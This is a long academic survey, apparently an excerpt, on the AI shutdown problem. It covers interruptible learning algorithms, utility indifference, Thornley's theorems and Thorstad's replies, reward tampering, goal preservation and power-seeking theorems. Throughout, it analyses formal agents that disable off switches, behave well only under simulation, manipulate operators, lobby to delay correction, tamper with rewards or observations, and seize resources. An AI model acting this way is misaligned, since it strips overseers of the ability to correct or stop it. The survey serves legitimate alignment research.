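Suppose that when the operator presses the switch, "stop" replaces the robot's action "continue", and the robot has to learn whether disabling the switch is worthwhile. Q-learning, which ignores overrides, values leaving the switch at 10 and disabling it at 9, so the robot leaves it alone. Sarsa, a related algorithm, estimates values from the next action. The version that Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa uses the action that occurred, including any override. It values leaving the switch at 8 and disabling it at 9, so the robot disables it. Virtual Sarsa uses the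 action the robot's policy would have chosen and gives the same result as Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which select whole policies by their total reward, also learn to disable the switch.

Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference depended on whether an algorithm was on-policy, evaluating the policy it follows, or off-policy, evaluating a different one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

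Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in three small simulated environments. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, which then made many of its actions random. In the third, the agent chose between a real task and a simulated one and could cheat at either. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and aborted the task if the policy cheated in the simulation.

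| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would cheat in both, and is caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, would cheat in both, and is caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and cheats |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real task and cheats, but behaves well in simulation |

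In the third environment, honest work on the real task gave a reward of 2, cheating at the simulated task gave 1, and cheating at the real task gave 3, or −3 if the supervisor aborted it. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which was also the most deceptive. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward is faulty.

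As the whisky results show, an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act. Developers can avoid this by choosing what to record as an override and what as an effect of the environment. If they record the whisky's effect as part of the environment, Q-learning learns not to drink. Likewise, if they record the operator's press as part of the environment, Q-learning assigns a value of 8 to leaving the switch alone and disables it.

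The theoretical results for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to algorithms that store a separate value for every state-action pair and try every pair infinitely often. The experiments didn't include the policy-gradient methods that developers use to train language models, so they don't show whether those methods would learn to avoid interruption.

### Utility indifference

Designers can also compensate the robot for shutdown. Suppose the robot again cares only about its task but receives 10 whenever the operator presses the switch.

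Leave the switch: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10

Disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

The robot leaves the switch alone. This method is called utility indifference, because the reward for shutdown makes it as good for the robot as carrying on. To do this, the reward has to match what the robot would otherwise have received. Here any reward above 5 is enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch, but a reward of 12 would give it a reason to press the switch itself. If the task were worth 30 and the reward stayed at 10, the robot would disable the switch, since that would yield 29 and leaving it alone would yield 26.

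The method has several known failures, even when the payment is right:

- **The robot may dismantle the switch for a small gain.** Carey points out that a system could find another use for the switch's parts. If disabling the switch earned the robot 0.1 instead of costing 1, disabling it would yield 10.1 against 10 for leaving it.
- **It has no reason to maintain the switch.** If the switch is broken and repairing it costs 0.1, the robot gets 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by doing nothing. For the same reason, it may build other systems that have no switch.
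- **It doesn't care whether the operator is well informed.** Carey and Everitt describe a system that earns slightly more by manipulating its operator, who may then fail to request shutdown when it is needed. Utility indifference leads the system to manipulate, and the human's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 for shutdown.

A variant called causal indifference fixes the second failure. The system chooses a policy that does well both if someone intervenes to request shutdown and if someone intervenes to prevent the request, and it ignores its own influence on which happens. A large penalty for failing to shut down in the first case makes repairing the switch worth the loss of 0.1. But a causally indifferent system still manipulates the operator in Carey and Everitt's example, since neither method rewards it for helping the operator decide well.

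### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that suggest the difficulty is more general and that a better-designed utility function may not solve it. The theorems concern agents with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions).

The first theorem is about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions change only the probability of a press. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. Most of the conditions are modest, such as that the agent plans at least one step ahead, has transitive preferences and prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The most questionable condition is that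 the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

This result doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that useful agents can rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory, which ends in shutdown, or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it is indifferent between 2 facts in a short trajectory and 1 in a long one. If its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of which other options are available, it must then prefer 2 facts in a long trajectory to 2 in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory, so it must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

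The third theorem deals with agents that must give something up to manipulate the button. An agent that will give up a little now for more later will sometimes also make a sacrifice now to influence a later shutdown. For example, suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind whether shutdown comes before or after a day on which it discovers nothing. It will then give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow.

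Making the agent impatient reduces this incentive but also makes the agent less useful. Suppose our robot immediately loses 1 if it disables the switch, while the reward for the task comes later and counts for only 40% as much. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and disabling it is worth 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot leaves it alone. But the robot would also refuse to give up 5 now to complete a task that yields 10 later.

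Thornley presents the theorems as a guide to possible solutions, since any agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Developers could try to train agents to be averse to manipulating the button. But an agent punished for blocking access to it might learn to avoid only that method, and could still use threats, misleading arguments or a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to manipulate the button. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of the solution.

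### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. For example, a delivery robot might prefer delivering 4 parcels to 3 before an early shutdown, and 9 to 8 in a full day, but have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. This lack of preference must be a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, rather than indifference. If the robot were indifferent between 4 parcels in a short day and 8 in a full day, it would prefer 9 in a full day to 4 in a short one, and would have a reason to stay on.

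POST doesn't determine what the robot will do with its switch, because leaving the switch alone is a gamble between trajectories of different lengths. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who included Thornley, therefore trained agents to choose randomly between lengths, using small grids in which the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the two measures they used. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

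Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

An agent that chooses each of two possible game lengths half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what humans want. It attaches a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to every act the system might perform, and requires preferences between acts and preferences about the instruction to be independent of each other.

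### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems have little bearing on the cases that matter most, in which a system would cause an existential catastrophe and someone asks it to stop. The first theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has made a request. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than not, but would rather obey once told to drop it.

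A shutdown request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and it also becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that respects human preferences is therefore not indifferent between obeying the request and resisting it, which violates the theorem's condition about manipulation. Thorstad accepts that systems will not always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

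The effect of a request to stop depends on what the robot values. Suppose the robot shares the operator's utility and the operator errs 10% of the time. A request to stop raises the probability of the bad case from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. Continuing is then worth about −10.8, so the robot should stop. But if the robot cares only about its task, it learns from the request only that the operator is about to press the switch. If the probability of a press rises to 0.9, leaving the switch yields 1 and disabling it still yields 9, so the request makes the robot more likely to resist.

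Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that shutdown will be difficult, because they don't show that trained systems will disregard human preferences. But Thorstad's reply doesn't show that shutdown will be easy, since Carey's faulty robot tries to serve the human and still ignores the request to shut down because it misunderstands what the human wants.

Thorstad's second objection is that POST imposes a "safety tax", a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects both coins. A neutral agent extends it only half the time and so collects fewer coins on average, yet it receives the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares it only with other policies for games of the same length. Even if the longer game contained a thousand coins,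 the neutral agent would still extend it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Some of this loss is intended, because when the robot leaves its switch alone and gets 8 instead of 9, the operator keeps the ability to stop it. But a preference that depends only on length is the same whether the robot stays on by disabling the switch or by recharging a battery, so the robot would lose its reason to do either.

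## Testing for an incentive to change the reward or protect the goal

Operators can also correct a system without switching it off, by changing its reward function. The system may have an incentive to prevent the change or to make a change of its own. Everitt and colleagues study both possibilities in a paper on reward tampering, which means inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. A cleaning robot that edits the dirt counter is tampering, whereas one that tips out dirt so that it can collect it again is exploiting a badly chosen reward function.

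### Three targets

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the reward function that the computer is running at time t its own node, Θₜ, so the reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The agent can then raise the reward in three ways without doing the task.

The first path runs from the action through the reward function to the reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The second path runs from the action to the feedback that trains the reward function, then through the reward function to the reward. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might design an update for itself. The third path runs through the observations that the reward function reads, without changing the function itself. A self-driving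 car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat the first two as one problem because both result in a different reward function. Separating them is useful here because some agents have an incentive to affect the feedback but can't change what they are ultimately scored on.

A standard agent, which maximises the rewards it will actually receive, can have an instrumental control incentive on all three targets. The paper illustrates this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the reward function. Stepping on one special square reverses the reward for rocks, and stepping on another reverses the reward for diamonds. A standard agent's best policy is to make both rewarding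 and then collect both. In another version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

### Agents that use their current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem when designing agents that could rewrite their own code. His solution was for the agent to judge every future state by the reward function it has when it makes the decision. At time k, it maximises

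Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The agent can't influence Θₖ, which is already settled when it chooses. But its reward function may change at the next step, and it will then act on the new one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how they plan in this situation. A foresighted agent ("TI-considering" in the paper, where TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts what it will do after its reward function changes. An oblivious agent ("TI-ignoring") plans as if it would keep following its current reward function.

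Suppose a robot gets 1 for each rock and nothing for diamonds, and the operator plans to reverse this after the first step. In the second step, the robot can collect either 3 rocks or 3 diamonds. In the first step it has three options. It can collect 3 rocks and accept the correction, or collect only 2 and use the remaining time to block it. It can also collect nothing and rewrite its reward function to pay 10 in the second step whatever it does, in which case it will then do nothing. The three kinds of agent value these options as follows:

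| First step | Standard agent | Foresighted agent | Oblivious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Block the correction | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

The standard agent rewrites its reward function. The foresighted agent does not, but it blocks the operator's correction because it predicts that the correction would make it collect diamonds, which are worth nothing to it now. The oblivious agent accepts the correction because it wrongly expects to collect rocks in the second step either way, but it then collects diamonds.

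In the foresighted agent's diagram, a path runs from its first action through the later reward function and the later action to the number of rocks. This path gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The oblivious agent's diagram has no arrow from the later reward function to the later action, so that agent has no such incentive.

Obliviousness also has a drawback. Suppose a shortcut lets the robot collect 4 rocks in the first step but damages its memory, so that it does nothing in the second. The foresighted agent values the shortcut at 4 and rejects it. The oblivious agent values it at 4 + 3 = 7 and takes it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They suggest that Q-learning may be naturally oblivious and some variants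 of Sarsa naturally foresighted, which fits the results on interruption.

A standard agent may also resist correction. The one in the table is willing to accept correction only because diamonds and rocks give the same reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide to stop petrol production and press a button, which changes the reward for each new petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and lobby to change when people press the button. If lobbying once delays the press by a full step, the agent loses 2 by building one fewer petrol car but gains 10, because a step of petrol production gives a reward of 20 and a step of electric production gives 10. The simulated agent lobbied for delay whenever it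 had any power to, and with enough power it delayed the press beyond the factory's 25-step lifetime. Raising the reward for electric cars built after the press to 2 stopped the lobbying, but raising it to 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press.

### The assumptions behind these results

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues claim that a foresighted agent's only instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. This requires three assumptions, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagram:

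- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent may alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. A function that paid the robot for still valuing rocks would violate this.

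The claim that an oblivious agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function needs only the first and third.

### Feedback and observations

The foresighted agent also has an incentive to influence the feedback. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while the oblivious agent takes the direct route past the user and ends up gathering diamonds, as intended.

A third design, direct learning, removes the path from feedback to reward, so the feedback is only evidence about what the user wants. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as it can. This incentive is usually desirable, but it could also lead an agent to forcibly interrogate the user. The design also depends on a correct account of how feedback relates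 to what the user wants. The designer has to supply this account because the agent never observes the true reward. If the account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction, as Carey's faulty robot did.

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function may still tamper with its observations, because a convincing picture of a diamond satisfies that function too. If the agent also needs the reward function's camera to navigate, it has some reason not to cover the lens, but that reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera.

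Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled this problem with a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument for an agent whose reward is at most 1 per step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and r the average reward it can earn honestly if it does. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the agent uses the box if

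P > 1 / (2 − r)

For r = 0.5 this means a probability above 2/3, and the agent can become more confident than that by exploring.

Hibbard's remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. In one example, the agent scores 1 when its action matches a hidden variable, which it can infer only from its observations. Faking them would make its guesses worse, so it has a reason not to. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent no longer has this reason once it has learned the rules. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add that the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If retraining changes how the agent encodes them, so that (0.9, 0.1) now means what (0.1, 0.9) used to mean, the same reward function will favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans ahead therefore has an incentive to preserve its predictive model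 as well.

### The argument that rational agents preserve their goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone gave it a different goal, it would make fewer paperclips, so by default it has a reason to prevent the change.

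In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. A "realistic" agent anticipates how a modification will affect its later actions and uses its current utility function to judge the results. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current utility function but overlooks those effects. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then.

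In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 in every situation. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, using the bug gives a hedonistic agent a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible. Playing honestly with an average utility of 0.5 would give it only 5, so it uses the bug. The realistic agent doesn't, because it currently values winning and foresees that it would stop trying to win. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

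According to the theorem, realistic agents switch only to policies that are still optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations they actually reach. They can therefore accept harmless changes, such as faster code. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program so that it reports a win, since that changes an observation and not the utility function.

Goal preservation can be bad for the designer. If the original utility function contains a mistake, a realistic agent resists having it corrected. An agent that learns its values by updating its utility function may modify itself to stop learning, and an agent whose exploration lowers its expected utility may stop exploring.

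The result also assumes perfect rationality. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless for agents with bounded rationality. Even for perfectly rational agents, Everitt, Filan and colleagues themselves call the conclusion "nearly tautological", because realistic agents maximise their original utility function and so do well by it.

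### The timing objection

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to apply whatever the agent's final goals are. But means-rationality only requires an agent to adopt suitable means to the goals it has at the time. An agent that drops a goal on Monday and does nothing to achieve it on Tuesday has not neglected any goal it has on Tuesday.

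One reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that the mistake happens on Monday. They answer that when an agent abandons a goal, any resulting failure to achieve it can come only later, when the agent no longer has the goal.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* illustrates the objection with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it. On the critic's account, means-irrationality is neglecting a necessary means to a goal one has, even if one no longer has the goal when the failure occurs. Marian has to keep her goal in order to finish the wall, so keeping it is a necessary means.

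Southan narrows the claim in the discussion, granting that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper argues only that AI systems would not be instrumentally irrational to abandon their goals, not that they will do so. Southan also suggests that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have that goal by then.

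Whether this works depends on the goal. Southan gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. If she counts only refusals made while she has this goal, she scores 0 refusals whether she keeps it or drops it, so she has no reason to keep it. But if she counts cakes eaten, and someone is going to offer her one, she scores 1 if she keeps the goal and 0 if she drops it. Marian's goal is also about the world, since a blue wall fulfills it whatever she wants by then. In a diagram, a goal that matters only while the agent has it needs an arrow from the later goal to the utility node, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues' third assumption rules out. The timing objection is therefore correct that instrumental rationality alone doesn't imply goal preservation, but the critic is right about any agent that has a state of the world as its goal and judges the future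 by that goal.

Another participant thought that AI systems would probably have goals of this kind, because humans do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems without them. The participant also pointed out that an agent scoring each moment by the goal it has at that moment would, like the hedonistic chess player, want to adopt very easy goals. Southan found the prediction about AI systems plausible, but replied that it rests on more than instrumental rationality, whereas Omohundro's argument is meant to cover even minds very unlike ours.

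### Whether advanced agents would take over their own reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must infer its goal from the rewards it observes. If people send it a large reward whenever a room is tidy, the agent may conclude that its goal is a tidy room, or that its goal is the arrival of the reward signal. Both hypotheses fit the data as long as the signal arrives exactly when the room is tidy. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second hypothesis, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere with the signal.

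Some arithmetic shows how little suspicion this takes. Suppose the agent has 100 steps and earns 0.6 per step by tidying, for a total of 60. It can spend one step sending itself the signal. If the signal is what counts, it gets 1 on that step and on every later one, for a total of 100. If not, it gets 0 on that step and goes back to tidying, for a total of 59.4. With probability p that the signal is what counts, the test is worthwhile if

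100p + 59.4(1 − p) > 60

which holds when p is above about 1.5%.

The argument therefore requires an agent that thinks of the second hypothesis, has no strong bias against it and can test it without giving up much. The agent must also have enough freedom to interfere with the signal, perhaps through internet access, and be able to overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares beating such an agent to beating AlphaGo at Go. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

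The first step of the argument fails for a system that doesn't pursue reward, because it doesn't treat reward as information about what to pursue. Turner's tidying robot, for example, would lose a step of tidying by testing the reward signal and gain nothing. A frozen policy that no longer receives reward has no signal to interfere with.

Cohen and colleagues' argument also doesn't apply to an agent that learns from reward but is sufficiently biased against the second hypothesis. In de Font-Reaulx's food example, the agent considers only whether the food is good or bad, so it assigns no probability to the idea that the signal is valuable in itself. This raises the question of how developers could make sure that a trained system had this bias.

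The assumptions about ability don't depend on what the system pursues. A capable system that cares only about tidy rooms could still interfere with its reward if it has foresight and expects further training to change its goal. It would do so to stop the updates, and might do so even if this meant receiving no reward.

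## Whether self-preservation follows for most possible goals

The robot disabled its switch because it couldn't finish its task while it was off, not because it valued survival itself. If the same holds for most goals, an analyst who doesn't know what belongs in a system's utility node could still predict that the system will resist shutdown. The claim that it does hold for most goals is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means.

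### The argument

Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, unless its designers took precautions. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, listing self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources among the convergent means. Bostrom also holds the orthogonality thesis, that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both theses are right, we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence, but we can still predict some of what it will do.

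Thorstad sets out the argument for self-preservation as a premise and two inferences:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
2. Therefore, agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Therefore, they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* mentions obvious exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence, and one that wants to fetch a quart of milk as quickly as possible and would only lose time by hoarding resources. The thesis is about most goals, so these exceptions don't refute it, but they show that testing it requires some way of counting goals.

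The step from 1 to 2 can also fail. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with many of a person's goals, yet trying to become a billionaire can still be irrational because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. Similarly, the robot from the shutdown example would benefit from being certain to stay on, but it leaves the switch alone when the operator rarely presses it.

### A case with four outcomes

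Suppose an agent can bring about any one of four outcomes: shutdown, A, B or C. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the four utilities as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility, so shutdown is best for a quarter of goals, and the agent avoids it for the other three quarters.

We can get the same answer by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so the goals that favour avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favour shutdown by three to one. The same ratio holds for any four different numbers, and with n alternatives to shutdown it is n to one.

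### Power and symmetry

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved more general results of this kind for Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the discounted total reward of an optimal policy that starts in state s, and the expectation is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the reward for the state it is in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can go to A, B or C and stay there has a power of 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws.

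These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If only shutdown ever earned a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare permutations of a reward function, which rearrange the same rewards among the states, like the 24 assignments above. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as the second.

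The proof relies on symmetry in the environment. Suppose swapping the labels of some states turns every future available after shutdown into one available after staying on. The same swap turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited time tend not to end up permanently in any one particular state if there are others they could stay in. Since an agent can't leave the shutdown state, it tends to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, one direction may lead straight to a ghost and "game over", while the others leave thousands of possible final situations open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the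 game's actual score. The result is weaker for states the agent can leave, such as the centre of a room, where a robot will tend not to stay forever but may well pass through.

The proportion of goals for which an agent avoids shutdown also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose that staying on leads first to a corridor and then to A, B or C. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with the corridor, and avoids shutdown for half of all goals. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the proportion approaches three quarters.

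The best action doesn't always lead to the more powerful state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Going to a powerful state can be a detour, as going to an airport is for someone whose destination is a short drive away. Shutdown can't be attractive as a shortcut to another state, because it doesn't lead to one.

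### Gallow's three biases

Gallow studies the same question with decision theory. He imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. He assumes that these numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, because the difference between their expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. So for any particular plan that keeps Sia running, there is only a 50% chance that Sia prefers it to shutdown.

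With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds three biases, the first of which is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has a standard deviation of

σ × √(sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility across possible goals is σ if the act has one certain outcome and 0.71σ if it has an even chance of two outcomes. An act with a larger standard deviation is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

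This bias can work for or against shutdown. Suppose the outcome of shutdown is certain, while A, B and C are now plans that could each lead to a huge number of outcomes. The expected utilities of the plans are then all close to average, so shutdown is best almost half the time. If instead the plans have certain outcomes and shutdown could lead to a huge number of outcomes, shutdown is best only when all three plans are worse than average, which happens about one time in eight. Gallow proves that with four acts, the probability that a given act is best can't be lower than this. Gallow also suggests that a novel and disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down.

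The second bias is towards keeping one's current desires, in line with the argument for goal preservation. The third is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If all ten are equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first prize only one time in ten.

An agent that prefers more choices may still risk its survival to get them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which kills her with probability 1/6. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With random desires, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, and concludes that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote staying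 alive.

### Reconciling the two results

In the four-outcome case, both results are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Shutdown compared with | Assignments (out of 24) in which shutdown is best | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 12 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 8 | 1/3 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 1/4 |

Gallow's even odds apply to shutdown and one particular plan. But an agent can avoid shutdown by following any of the three plans, and for three quarters of goals, at least one of them is better than shutdown. If the agent first decides whether to stay on and chooses a plan afterwards, staying on leaves it more choices later, so Gallow's third bias favours staying on.

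Gallow is therefore right that random desires don't create a bias towards survival itself. But an off switch normally ends all the agent's later choices, so the third bias has the same effect as a bias towards survival. The prediction still depends on the assumptions of the four-outcome case, including that the agent loses nothing by avoiding shutdown.

### How to count outcomes and goals

The figure of one quarter depends on there being exactly one way to be shut down and three ways to stay on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) changes these numbers by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can only do harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outcomes outside it, the same counting argument implies that 97% of goals favour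 going to Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive options. If they accept the conclusion, they must also accept that developers can solve the problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that any sensible agent would see little difference between 97 ways of counting sheep, they give up the counting argument meant to show that agents avoid shutdown.

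The second reply is better, but it also applies to A, B and C. If A, B and C differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, they have the same utility, and shutdown is best for half of all goals instead of a quarter. The number of outcomes to count therefore depends on which differences matter to the agent, but the thesis was supposed to work without that information.

Dividing shutdown into several versions makes it more likely to be the best option only if the agent can choose between them. If chance decides whether shutdown happens on Monday or Tuesday, the expected utility of shutdown is an average over both days. By Gallow's first bias, this averaging makes shutdown less likely to be the best option.

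The other assumption is that every permutation of a goal is equally likely. Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent by permuting its values. Someone who assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her was not equally likely to have these values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

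Training could similarly favour some permutations over others. If it made each of the six assignments that favour shutdown nine times as likely as each of the other 18, the probability that shutdown is best would be 54/72, or three quarters. Turner and colleagues note that reward functions are not arbitrary, because designers try to specify good ones. But they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

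### Tarsney on power

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes weaker assumptions than Gallow does about the distribution over goals. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change their probability, no range of utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. Tarsney doesn't assume, as Gallow does, that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

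Tarsney describes a situation by the lotteries the agent can bring about from there, and compares four ways in which situation X can give an agent more power than situation Y:

| X gives more power than Y if its lotteries | How a random agent chooses between X and Y |
|---|---|
| Include all of Y's and others | More likely to choose X |
| Include all of Y's and everything close to them | Almost certain to choose X |
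| Include a relabelled copy of Y's and others | At least as likely to choose X |
| Include a relabelled copy of Y's and everything close to it | More likely to choose X |

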